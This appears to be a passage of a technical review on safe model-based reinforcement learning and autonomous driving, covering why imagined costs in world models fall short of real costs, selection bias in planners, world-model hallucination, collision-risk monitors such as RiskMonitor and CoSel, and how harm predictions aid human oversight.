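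*HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that the weight on the reward loss matters a great deal. In DreamerV2, the reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than the image loss. On a task where a robot had to raise a lever, the default model predicted that the lever moved with the arm when it had not, and predicted the wrong reward. Setting the reward loss weight to 100 corrected this, and the latent states gave better estimates of the true state. Training on the reward loss alone worked poorly.

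Their method, HarmonyDream, adjusts the weights automatically by giving each loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ a learned scale $\sigma_i$ and minimising

$$\sum_i\Big[\frac{\mathcal{L}_i}{\sigma_i}+\ln(1+\sigma_i)\Big].$$

Suppose the image loss is 2,000 and the cost loss is 0.056, the figure from the earlier example with 1 per cent violations. The cost term is about 0.003 per cent of the image term at equal weights, and would be about 21 per cent with the learned scales. Ma and colleagues tested the learned scales only for reward, and they found little benefit where the relevant objects were already prominent. Cost may behave differently from reward because it is 0 most of the time.

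Training the latent state to predict a single number, such as reward, does not always improve performance. When *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) blocked the reward loss from influencing the latent state, DreamerV2 did worse on 22 games, better on 15 and about the same on 18.

The two findings are therefore compatible if reconstruction put most of the hazard information into SafeDreamer's latent state and the cost loss added little more at its default weight. This explanation is a conjecture. A direct test would run scene pairs through SafeDreamer with and without the cost loss reaching the encoder, then repeat the maze comparison with image reconstruction and several label weights.

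Even a heavily weighted cost loss would not close an estimation gap. In the wax experiment, Kim and colleagues used the safety labels in training the whole world model, including the encoder, but the colour-only filter still left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials.

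## Why real cost exceeds imagined cost

A plan that looks safe in imagination can cause harm in practice because the latent state leaves out a hazard, the world model predicts the wrong next state, or the cost head misjudges a state. A planner that compares hundreds of plans also tends to pick one whose predicted cost is too low.

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, derived an exact formula for how much the world model and the cost head each add to the gap between real and imagined cost. "Real" here refers to the simulator that the agent acts in. Their agent, CA-MAMBA, controls a team, such as eight soldiers in a StarCraft battle or two controllers that each move three joints of the same running robot. Each team member has its own cost head, and the team's cost is the average of its members' costs. The policies train on 14-step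 imagined rollouts, and one Lagrange multiplier sets how heavily cost is penalized for the whole team.

After 100,000 steps of interaction, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both methods without a world model in 23 of 24 StarCraft settings. But it met only 5 of the 12 nonzero cost limits and none of the zero limits.

### An exact formula for the gap

Suppose the same policy runs for $H$ steps in the real environment and in the world model, from the same starting states. Let $J$ be the expected discounted cost of the real run and $\hat J$ that of the imagined run. Then

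$$J-\hat J=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(B_c(t)+\gamma B_V(t)\big).$$

Here $B_c(t)$ is the cost head's bias, the average amount by which the real cost of step $t$ exceeds the head's output. $B_V(t)$ is the world model's bias about where the agent goes next, measured by how much it changes the predicted cost of the remaining steps. Both are averages over the states the agent actually visits.

The proof is easiest to follow for two steps without discounting. Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the real costs of the two steps and $\hat c_0$ the cost head's output for the first. Let $\hat V(z)$ be the head's average output in latent state $z$ over the actions the policy might take there.

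1. The real cost is $\mathbb{E}[c_0]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[c_1]$.
2. The imagined cost is $\mathbb{E}[\hat c_0]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\hat V(z_1)]$, because the world model generates the next state $z_1$ and the cost head then scores it.
3. Subtract the imagined cost from the real cost, then add and subtract $\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\hat V(z_1)]$, the head's average output in the state that the agent really reaches.

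Grouping the terms gives

$$J-\hat J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[c_0-\hat c_0]}_{B_c(0)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[c_1-\hat V(z_1)]}_{B_c(1)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\hat V(z_1)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\hat V(z_1)]}_{B_V(0)}.$$

There is no world model bias at the second step because no cost remains to predict. The same argument applies at every step of longer rollouts.

Suppose a robot slides onto a hazard with a true cost of 1 half the time, but the world model predicts this only 30 per cent of the time. The cost head outputs 0.9 on the hazard and, correctly, 0 elsewhere. The expected real cost is 0.5 and the expected imagined cost is $0.3\times0.9=0.27$. Of the gap of 0.23, the cost head accounts for $0.5\times0.1=0.05$ and the world model for $0.2\times0.9=0.18$.

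Errors of opposite sign cancel, and an error in the world model, such as the wrong colour for a wall, adds to the gap only if it changes the predicted cost. The formula also attributes some of the cost head's errors to the world model. If the world model generates a distorted state that never occurs in reality and the cost head wrongly scores it as safe, the formula counts the error in $B_V$. A cost head can therefore pass every test on recorded data and still make imagined costs too low.

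Shmueli and Shperberg show that using a critic to estimate the cost beyond the last imagined step adds one more term, the critic's bias in the state where the rollout stops.

### How large the gap was

Shmueli and Shperberg compared real and imagined cost over 14 steps in 18 training runs, using the last tenth of each run. Imagined cost was lower than real cost in all but one run, where real cost was close to zero.

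In battles of eight against eight with a limit of zero casualties, the real cost averaged 1.08 and the imagined cost 0.73, a shortfall of 33 per cent. On HalfCheetah, the running robot, with a cost limit of 25, the shortfall was 35 per cent, but it varied widely across the three runs, at 68, 23 and 4 per cent. The comparison is also approximate, because it spreads each episode's real cost evenly over its steps and because the rollouts start from stored states, some of which earlier policies may have visited.

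The cost heads explain little of the gap. In the StarCraft runs, their bias on recorded data was about 0.0003 per step, which adds up to roughly 1 per cent of the gap. The world model's bias was positive in all three runs, as expected if the model predicts next states that are too safe. However, the estimate of 0.063 per step would produce a gap of about 0.8, more than twice the measured one. On HalfCheetah, the two estimated biases together account for only a tenth of the gap. The formula is exact, so these mismatches come from errors in estimating its terms. Part of the error may arise because Shmueli and Shperberg measured the world model's bias using the critic, which predicts cost beyond the 14 steps.

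### Why the safety margin was unusable

If a designer knew how large the two errors could be, a safety margin could cover them. Let $\epsilon_c$ be a bound on the cost head's bias, and let $\epsilon_P$ be a bound on the average distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next state, measured by the largest difference in the probability that they give any event. With $c_{\max}$ for the range of possible costs per step, $\gamma=0.99$ and 14 steps, the gap is at most

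$$13.1\,\epsilon_c+83.2\,c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P.$$

A policy whose imagined cost is below the limit by this margin is also safe in reality over those 14 steps. The gap between real and imagined cost cannot exceed $13.1\,c_{\max}$ under any model, so the margin is uninformative once $\epsilon_P$ exceeds about 0.16.

Training logs can't show that $\epsilon_P$ is below 0.16. They record the distance between the world model's prior and posterior, and only the posterior uses the next observation. This distance can be large even for a perfect model. If an obstacle turns left or right at random, a perfect prior gives each direction a probability of 0.5, and the posterior gives the observed direction a probability of 1, so the distance is 0.5. Shmueli and Shperberg measured distances of 0.66 per agent in the StarCraft runs and 0.73 on HalfCheetah, so the real error could be anywhere from small to very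 large.

### Setting the multiplier from real cost

CA-MAMBA avoids the margin by adjusting its multiplier $\lambda$ after each real episode:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha(\bar C-b)\big),$$

where $\bar C$ is the episode's measured cost, $b$ is the limit and $\alpha$ is a step size. SafeDreamer's planner also uses measured cost, but its policy trained in imagination uses imagined cost. If the world model underestimates cost by a third and the limit is 10, a multiplier based on imagined cost can settle when the real cost is 15. A multiplier based on measured cost can settle only where the real cost meets the limit.

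The policy still learns from imagined costs. CA-MAMBA rescales these before weighing them against reward, so underestimating every cost by a third would not change what the policy learns, but errors that differ between situations would.

Shmueli and Shperberg tested both rules, along with fixed multipliers. The table gives the average cost over three runs and its standard deviation. For a multiplier fixed at 1 on HalfCheetah, it gives the averages of two separate sets of three runs.

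| Multiplier | StarCraft, limit 0 | HalfCheetah, limit 5 | HalfCheetah, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From measured cost | 2.05 ± 0.42 | 18.2 ± 15.9 | 16.6 ± 2.0 |
| From imagined cost | 2.49 ± 0.43 | 29.1 ± 48.0 | 87.0 ± 75.0 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 ± 0.20 | 0.6 and 2.4 | 2.7 and 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 ± 0.95 | 474 ± 318 | 400 ± 381 |

Measured cost gave the lower average each time, but the evidence is weak. The StarCraft difference of 0.44 is about one standard deviation, and the win rate was 95 per cent under both rules. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 5, two of the three runs with imagined cost met the limit, but only one of the three with measured cost did.

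The StarCraft test also can't show where each rule's multiplier would settle, because the cost was always above zero and both multipliers were still rising. The multiplier based on measured cost had reached 0.54, and the other had reached 0.22. Some of that difference may come from scale, since one rule used the cost of a whole episode and the other used a discounted cost from partway through.

A multiplier fixed at 1 did better than both adjustable multipliers in StarCraft and met both limits on HalfCheetah. The adjustable multipliers' slow rise therefore probably mattered more than the choice between measured and imagined cost. But a fixed multiplier has to be chosen well. When it was set to 5, the StarCraft team learned to avoid fighting and won no battles.

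### A harm the cost head has never seen

No multiplier can help if the cost head gives harmful and harmless actions the same score. Shmueli and Shperberg show this with a one-step problem in which the cost limit is 0 and the training data contain no examples of the harm.

| Action | Reward | Real cost | Predicted cost | Predicted reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0-\lambda\times0=0$ |
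| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 | $1-\lambda\times0=1$ |

Each real violation raises $\lambda$, but the penalty stays at 0 because the predicted cost is 0, so $\lambda$ grows without limit and the policy keeps choosing the unsafe action. If the head predicted a cost of even 0.02 for that action, the policy would choose the safe one whenever $\lambda$ was above 50.

The example assumes that the cost head stops learning. An agent that keeps training would store its violations, and the head could learn from them, but only after the harm had happened and only if the latent state encoded the hazard. Shmueli and Shperberg have not measured how often CA-MAMBA's cost heads miss the steps on which a soldier dies. The small average bias doesn't rule out frequent misses, because missed deaths and false alarms can cancel out in the average.

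### How a planner selects underestimated costs

The lowest predicted cost, like a safety critic's lowest score, is usually an underestimate, even if the predictions are unbiased. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose 500 plans all have a true cost of 1, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average prediction is 1, but the lowest is about 0.09 on average. With 100 plans it would be about 0.25, and with 10 about 0.54. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu et al., 2026) shows that for a large number of plans $N$, the underestimate grows roughly like $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. Halving the errors therefore reduces the underestimate far more than halving the number of plans.

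In practice the errors are correlated, because all the plans start from the same latent state and use the same world model. An error shared by all plans shifts every prediction equally and doesn't change which plan has the lowest predicted cost. In the example, that lowest predicted cost would average about 0.36 if half the variance were shared, and 0.71 if 90 per cent were.

Errors shared by all plans are still dangerous when a planner compares costs with a limit. If the world model underestimates every plan's cost by 0.3, the ranking is unchanged, but plans with a true cost of 1.2 pass a limit of 1. SafeDreamer's planner rejects plans above a limit and then chooses by reward, so it is vulnerable both to shared errors and to errors that differ between plans.

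### Selection in learned planners

Jia and colleagues measured the effect in planners that try to reach a goal shown in an image. The cost in these tests is the predicted distance to the goal in latent space rather than a safety cost, but selection works the same way.

The researchers gave the planner 112 short tasks with a simulated robot arm, each with a known solution. The plan with the lowest predicted cost failed on 68 tasks, and in all 68 the real cost was higher than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3. Failed plans tend to have high real costs anyway, so it is more informative to compare how well real and predicted costs separated successes from failures. The cost computed from the images the robot reached had an AUC of 0.94, while the cost computed from predicted outcomes had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. The known solutions had a predicted cost of 0.58 and the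 planner's choices 0.32, so the planner chose plans that failed over ones that would have worked.

A search four times as large found plans with lower predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks, but changes in predicted cost had almost no correlation with changes in real cost. On PushT, a simpler task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, the correlation was 0.51 with one world model and 0.24 with another. With the first model, the larger search solved 70 of 96 episodes, compared with 62 for the smaller search. More search helps when the prediction errors are small compared with the differences between plans.

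In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) ran 128 plans from the final stage of each search in the simulator. They found that between 35 and 83 per cent of the variance in the cost errors was shared by all plans from the same starting state. In the example with 500 plans, if the remaining errors were independent, the plan with the lowest predicted cost would have a predicted cost between 0.27 and 0.62. When the planner had more plans to choose from, its choices soon stopped improving, whereas choices based on true outcomes continued to improve.

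Averaging several world models reduces the errors they don't share. But Lu and colleagues found that copies trained in the same way shared most of their errors, typically 80 per cent or more. If three copies share 80 per cent of their error, averaging them lowers the error's standard deviation by only 7 per cent, so the lowest predicted cost in the original example would be about 0.15 instead of 0.09. Even so, a planner that averaged three copies and penalised disagreement solved 92.0 per cent of PushT scenes, compared with 89.6 per cent for a single copy.

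Some of the optimism in learned planners has causes other than selection. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the predicted and actual return of plans on PointGoal1. All the planners overestimated their return by about 2, including a gradient-based one that might have been expected to exploit errors more. The main cause is probably the network that estimates return beyond the planning horizon, whose estimates were deliberately pushed towards high values in training.

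Training in imagination is also a form of selection, because the policy moves towards behaviour with low predicted cost. This may explain part of CA-MAMBA's gap. However, in StarCraft runs the world model's estimated bias was positive under every multiplier rule, including the one that ignored cost. Training that ignores cost can't select for low predicted cost, so the world model must also have underestimated cost for other reasons.

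### World-model hallucination

One such reason is a lack of data. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied rollouts that look realistic but depart from what would really happen, which they call hallucination. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and found three types:

- **Perceptual hallucination:** the encoder misrepresents the current scene. For example, an unfamiliar maze can come out with the walls of a maze from the training data.
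- **Ignored actions:** the prediction hardly depends on the action. A safety predictor would then give braking and accelerating nearly the same risk.
- **Scene divergence:** something impossible happens during the rollout, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang used three signals to detect hallucination without labels. The first is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction is still changing in the later stages of generation. The third is how much the prediction varies when it is generated several times with different random noise. They divided each signal by the usual amount of motion in the task, because fast scenes raise all three.

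Each signal's correlation with rollout quality had an absolute value of about 0.80. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.89 for detecting ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for detecting scene divergence. But the amount of motion alone reached 0.93 for scene divergence, so the signals add little there. The AUC figures also aggregate results by task, so they don't show whether a signal could identify the one dangerous step in a rollout. If an obstacle vanishes and leaves ordinary empty floor, the predicted state may change little when it is decoded and encoded again.

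To prevent hallucination, Hansen and Wang sampled training data equally from each task, which improved the rollouts. They also collected new data on ten unfamiliar tasks by planning towards states where the signals predicted hallucination. With 50 recordings per task, the average planning score rose from 0.276 to 0.325. The same amount of data from random actions gave 0.228, and data from experts or human players gave 0.362. These scores come from three episodes per task and measure success, not safety. On a physical robot, seeking out states that the model predicts badly could cause accidents.

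### Replanning, short horizons and fresh data

Replanning after each action replaces the predicted state with one based on a new image, so errors late in a plan often do no harm. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, further training closed 57 per cent of the gap between the world model's choices and choices based on true outcomes. But the success rate with replanning stayed at about 90 per cent, probably because replanning was already correcting many bad choices.

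Replanning can't undo harm and can come too late to prevent it. *Towards Safe World Models* gives the hypothetical example of a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle and plans a path through it. If its controls respond with a delay, the robot may not have time to stop when the obstacle comes into view. Replanning also picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost from many candidates at every step, so it can favour underestimated costs each time.

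Shorter horizons give errors less time to build up. In the margin formula, cutting the horizon from 14 steps to 7 reduces the coefficient of the world model's error from 83.2 to about 20. But the agent then depends more on a critic for everything after step 7, and the critic has its own bias. On PointGoal1, planners with a 30-step horizon were less than a fifth more optimistic than those with a 10-step horizon, so shortening the horizon would have removed little of that optimism. The comparison did not use exactly the same world models, however.

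Training on data from the plans the agent chooses should correct selection errors most directly, because the agent tends to underestimate the costs of those plans. However, Lu and colleagues added executed plans to the training data on familiar tasks and found no detectable improvement in the planner's choices. CA-MAMBA trains on its own new episodes throughout, but its imagined costs were still about a third too low at the end. Hansen and Wang found gains, but on unfamiliar tasks where the model lacked basic information. New data may therefore help more with large gaps in experience than with small errors in ranking similar plans.

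When retraining is impractical, a designer can try to correct the predictions of a fixed model. *MEND* (2026) does this by detecting a hallucinated prediction, finding which parts are wrong and correcting only those.

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) offers a rule for deciding when to act, run more rollouts or collect new data. If two actions' predicted values differ by no more than twice the model's error, the predictions don't establish which action is better. With an error of 0.2, for example, predicted values of 0.8 and 0.5 are too close to rank the actions. The rule depends on a realistic error estimate, and the typical error underestimates the error for the plan a planner picks. In the example with 500 plans, the typical error is 0.3, but the chosen plan's error is about 0.9.

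## How well driving systems predict their own collisions

The German road tests by Abouelazm and colleagues showed that a driving planner can have a low collision rate and still be poor at identifying which plans are dangerous. A correct warning can also come too late for the car to brake. Collision rates, warning accuracy and the effect of acting on warnings therefore need separate tests.

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran all of these tests on RiskMonitor, a small network that predicts whether a planner's chosen trajectory will lead to a collision. They attached it to four planners that turn sensor data directly into trajectories: UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive.

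### How RiskMonitor works

RiskMonitor combines a planner's internal tokens to predict the probability of a collision within the next three seconds. The planner has a token for the car's own plan and one for each nearby road user. Each token is a vector from which the planner's last layers compute a trajectory. The planner stays frozen while RiskMonitor is trained, so the training does not change how the car drives.

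The labels come from the planner's collision loss, a training penalty that is positive when the plan brings the car within 1 metre of another road user's recorded position, so "collision" here includes near misses. About 8 per cent of UniAD's plans on the nuScenes recordings count as collisions, compared with 0.6 per cent at three seconds under UniAD's own measure. The 1-metre margin probably explains part of the difference. The labels also do not reflect a final step in which UniAD moves its plans away from obstacles.

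The basic version, RiskMonitor-T, uses only the tokens. RiskMonitor-G adds geometry, namely the displacement between the car's planned position and each road user's predicted position at every half-second. It also scores each road user separately and adds the highest score to its output, because hitting any one of them counts as a collision.

### Comparison with a simple rule

A much simpler check, which needs no training, applies the 1-metre rule to the planner's own forecasts and raises an alarm if they show any road user coming too close. For UniAD and VAD, Xiong and colleagues also retrained parts of the planner five times, applied this rule to each copy's forecasts, and combined the results by vote.

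The table shows each method's precision on nuScenes when it catches 50 per cent of collisions, followed by its precision at 70 per cent.

| Planner | Simple rule | Five-copy vote | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 57.9% / 19.3% | 59.0% / 35.5% | 33.5% / 23.9% | 63.1% / 37.2% |
| VAD | 27.7% / 11.1% | 21.4% / 10.6% | 35.4% / 22.7% | 46.5% / 37.4% |
| GenAD | 66.0% / 14.7% | not tested | 41.7% / 31.3% | 59.3% / 42.8% |
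| SparseDrive | 72.8% / 15.2% | not tested | 43.3% / 28.0% | 54.3% / 36.8% |

At 50 per cent, the rule had higher precision than RiskMonitor-G on GenAD and SparseDrive, though neither difference was statistically significant. But the rule flags only 45 to 61 per cent of collisions. It gives every plan it doesn't flag a score of zero, so it cannot rank those plans, and its precision falls sharply when it has to catch more collisions. RiskMonitor-G's AUC was about 0.90 on every planner, against 0.72 to 0.79 for the rule.

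General uncertainty was a poor substitute for either. The spread of the five UniAD copies' planned endpoints had an AUC of 0.60, about the same as model disagreement in Wang's robot arena.

A monitor may not need the planner's internal tokens. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) predicted when VAD's plan would differ from the human driver's path by more than 2 metres on average. A monitor using internal planning features had an AUC of 0.868. One using only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned trajectory reached 0.924, and adding the internal features brought no clear improvement. This error is partly defined by the planned trajectory, which could favour the simpler monitor, but the internal features also brought no clear benefit for other kinds of failure, including coming too close to other road users.

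Xiong and colleagues did not test a learned monitor that had the geometry but not the tokens, so much of RiskMonitor-G's advantage may come from geometry alone. The best argument for tokens is that they can contain traces of objects that the planner failed to detect. Such objects were involved in 11 to 21 per cent of the collisions. At a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, RiskMonitor-T predicted 43 to 52 per cent of these collisions on three planners. It predicted 12.5 per cent on UniAD, which passes only tracked objects to its later stages.

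### Why precision was higher in simulation

When RiskMonitor-G caught 50 per cent of collisions, its precision was 63.1 per cent for UniAD on nuScenes and 95.0 per cent in the NeuroNCAP simulator. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) built NeuroNCAP from recorded drives. It renders new camera images as the car moves and stages dangerous situations modelled on European car safety tests.

The monitor was hardly any better at avoiding false alarms in the simulator. If $\pi$ is the share of plans that are dangerous, $r$ the share of those that the monitor catches and $p$ its precision, then

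$$\text{false alarm rate}=\frac{r\,\pi\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-\pi)}.$$

On nuScenes, the share of dangerous plans, $\pi$, is 0.081 and the false alarm rate is 2.6 per cent. In the NeuroNCAP data, which Xiong and colleagues balanced, $\pi$ is 0.504 and the false alarm rate is 2.7 per cent. Precision is higher on NeuroNCAP because a larger share of the plans are dangerous. If only one plan in 1,000 were dangerous, a monitor with the same error rates would have a precision of about 2 per cent.

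For a passenger, the number of false alarms per minute matters more than the number per frame. Xiong and colleagues therefore merged consecutive alarms into one event and called it false if no labelled collision occurred during the event or in the next three seconds. At one false event every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G caught 34 to 54 per cent of collision episodes, depending on the planner. At one every 30 seconds, it caught 71 to 84 per cent. At one per minute, the simple rule did about as well as RiskMonitor-G on UniAD and VAD, and the two did not differ significantly on SparseDrive.

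These rates are far too high for a car that brakes on every alarm. The nuScenes test set contains only 50 minutes of driving, which is too little to measure how many collisions the monitor would catch at, say, one false alarm an hour. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that the monitor is ready for real roads.

### Braking on the alarm

In NeuroNCAP, Xiong and colleagues made UniAD brake to a standstill at the first alarm and stay stopped until the run ended. They ran each system 1,000 times, and the averages below weight the three scenario types equally.

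| Collision rate | UniAD | With simple rule | With RiskMonitor-T | With RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

Acting on the warning clearly reduced collisions, but the simple rule achieved about three quarters of RiskMonitor-G's reduction. The rule and RiskMonitor-G were nearly equal except with oncoming vehicles, where the rule hardly helped and RiskMonitor-T did best. An oncoming vehicle can hit a car that has already stopped, so the collision rate may understate the benefit of braking. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) explains that NeuroNCAP also has a score that gives credit for a lower impact speed.

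Every scenario in the test is dangerous, so it cannot measure needless stops, and a car that braked at the start of every run might also do well. On the simulator data used to set the braking thresholds, RiskMonitor-G raised false alarms on 6 to 20 per cent of safe planning steps, depending on the scenes. With a brake that never releases, a single false alarm ends the trip. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that frequent emergency braking also risks rear-end collisions.

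### What recorded drives leave out

The nuScenes tests are open-loop, meaning the planner proposes a trajectory but the car still follows the human driver's recorded path. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the planner's trajectory, which affects the situations it faces next.

Suppose a planner drifts 10 cm to the right every half-second. In an open-loop test, each new frame puts the car back where the human driver was, but in a closed-loop test the errors add up, so after ten seconds the car is 2 metres off course and may be heading for a parked van. Testing a monitor only on recordings leaves out the situations that such errors cause. The other road users also repeat their recorded movements, which causes the problems described in the section on cost volumes.

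Researchers have criticised planning scores on nuScenes for related reasons. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes a small network that used only data such as the car's past path and speed, without cameras or LiDAR. It performed about as well as planners that used those sensors, and its average distance from the human driver's path was about 20 per cent lower. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that the car's speed, acceleration and turning angle largely determined the trajectories of planners that received them.

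*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) replied that open-loop tests are fast and still useful, and that the fault lies in the choice of test data and metrics. This is a fair defence of open-loop testing, but in the NeuroNCAP results from the same year, planners that did well in ordinary open-loop tests had critical failures in the staged scenarios.

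### What current benchmarks measure

Newer benchmarks address parts of the problem. The second version of NAVSIM starts with a plan from a real recording, then renders about a dozen new views from positions around the end of a four-second plan. The planner plans again from each view, and the final score multiplies the results of the two stages. This tests recovery from unfamiliar positions without a full interactive simulation. In Bench2Drive, the car drives whole routes among simulated traffic that reacts.

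Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results across benchmarks. Among seven planners, distance from the human path did not correlate significantly with the closed-loop driving score. The total score on the first version of NAVSIM, however, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight planners. Its progress component had a correlation of 0.83, but its collision component had only 0.45. The collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, so there was little variation to correlate with the driving score.

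SafeDrive had the best collision score of the planners compared but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving and running out of time. However, they also say that the scoring protocol used for these results moves slow driving to a separate metric and relaxes the time limit, so their explanation is doubtful.

Closed-loop tests can still reveal the drawbacks of caution. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested CLAP-AD on VAD. When they raised the minimum safety score for a speed from 0.3 to 0.5, the car sometimes stalled, and its driving score on Bench2Drive fell from 75.0 to 71.2. *WorkIng* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in simulated highway work zones, where two planners had almost the same driving score but one made more progress and the other committed fewer infractions. Replayed recordings could not show this trade-off, because the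 recording fixes how far the car travels.

Closed-loop scores also have flaws. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still; the two had a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. A monitor that caused needless stops could therefore raise the comfort score. The benchmark's default controller can also override a model's steering and steer towards the next point on the route, so a collision may not result from the plan that the monitor judged.

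### Hazards outside the car's view

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) points out that any check that uses the planner's own forecasts inherits their errors. A better monitor may not help if a kiosk hides a pedestrian from the car. In *CoSel*, Li, Que and colleagues (2026) therefore add detections from roadside sensors and other vehicles.

CoSel leaves the planner unchanged and checks its candidate trajectories against a separate forecast. The estimated probability that a candidate is safe is

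$$P=\prod_i\Big[(1-e_i)+e_i\sum_m w_{im}s_{im}\Big],$$

where $e_i$ is the probability that detected road user $i$ really exists and $w_{im}$ is the probability of its possible future $m$. The value $s_{im}$ is 1 if the candidate avoids a collision in that future and 0 otherwise. Suppose a roadside sensor reports a cyclist who exists with probability 0.9 and has a 40 per cent chance of entering the car's path. Then $P=0.1+0.9\times0.6=0.64$, and the risk of 0.36 exceeds CoSel's limit of 0.3. The system switches to the nearest candidate within the limit, often the same path at a lower speed.

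In 72 staged simulations, Li and colleagues erased all pedestrians from the car's camera images and LiDAR data. CoSel collided in 19 scenarios, compared with 17 when the car's own sensors could detect the pedestrians. Without the roadside detections, it collided in 51. Collisions for CoDriving, which feeds roadside data directly into its planner, rose from 19 to 32. Imitating the expert driver offers little chance to learn the right response, because in 7,158 events where the expert braked, Li and colleagues found no sustained case of a hazard ahead that only the roadside sensor could detect. The simulations assume perfect communication, which real roads would not provide.

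CoSel's forecasts overestimate moderate risks and miss some real ones. In a separate test with constant-speed trajectories, a predicted risk of 35 per cent corresponded to a collision rate of 24 per cent. Of the trajectories with a predicted risk of zero, 7.1 per cent hit someone when the forecast used only the car's detections, and 2.9 per cent did when it also used roadside data.

In recorded simulations, a risk limit of 0.1 flagged all 11 of the planner's crashes in advance, while a limit of 0.3 flagged 9. However, the 0.1 limit also flagged 11.4 per cent of steps in harmless scenarios, compared with 5.4 per cent for the 0.3 limit.

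Before CoSel, Li and colleagues trained a network to predict collisions directly from candidate trajectories and detected objects. Its AUC was 0.945 on held-out data, but it flagged only 1 of 19 closed-loop pedestrian collisions one to two seconds before impact. With roadside detections and their speeds, it flagged 9.

The car could rarely use even those warnings to avoid a collision. In 18 of the 19 cases, the planner had discarded every safe speed before the network compared the final candidates. When Li and colleagues used the network to reject candidates earlier, it removed some at 49 per cent of decision steps, and average route completion fell from 93.6 to 74.5 per cent on the six routes they tested. CoSel therefore takes its candidates before the planner makes its final selection, and always includes stopping as one of them.

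## What a harm predictor can tell a human overseer

The argument that separate harm predictions make an agent easier to oversee has four premises: people can name and label the harm, the prediction is available before the agent acts, a person can understand it, and the agent's choice depends on it. Even when a warning is correct, a person may be unable to use it, as the planner was in Li and colleagues' tests.

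Suppose a kitchen robot is carrying a pan of hot soup, and collision is the only cost it has learned to predict. It turns sharply to avoid a chair and spills soup on somebody's foot. The robot didn't collide with anything, and its cost head had correctly predicted a 1 per cent chance of collision.

### Naming the harm

People can label many harms they couldn't define with a formula. Nakamura and colleagues' Skittles filter learned to recognise spills from one person's labels. An engineer could add a spill head to the soup robot the same way.

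A harm predictor can warn an overseer about spills only if someone has thought to specify them as a harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, argues that a foolproof specification might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. Since nobody can do that, it concludes that developers must accept less than a complete guarantee, as aviation does.

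Adding a cost for one harm can make another harm, one with no cost assigned, more likely. For example, if a soup-carrying robot's planner weighs collisions more heavily, the robot may swerve harder to avoid them and spill the soup.

*Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes harm that nobody specified from specified harm that the system underestimated. The survey attributes a failure to the earliest stage where something relevant to safety went wrong. An investigator can't identify that stage from the accident alone, and needs records of the predictions, the rejected plans and the action the robot carried out. For the soup robot, the log might show any of the following.

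| What the log shows | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No spill prediction | Nobody specified the harm | Define a spill cost and label examples |
| Spill risk 1%, soup stays in the pan in the imagined rollout | The world model predicted the wrong outcome | Record more sharp turns with a full pan |
| Spill risk 1%, soup leaves the pan in the imagined rollout | The cost head misjudged the outcome | Label more spills |
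| Spill risk 60%, robot turns anyway | The planner gave the prediction too little weight | Change the limit or the weight |

In the first case, better predictions would not help, because the robot already predicted everything it was meant to predict. In the next two cases, the cost function is fine but the estimate is wrong.

A low reading means only that the system does not predict the listed harms within its horizon. Even an accurate reading gives only a lower limit on the total risk, because unlisted harms can add to it. The reading can also be low because the latent state leaves out information about the hazard, such as how full the pan is. Calibration does not extend the reading to other harms, so a conformal threshold set from recorded collisions gives a bound on missed collisions but not on missed spills.

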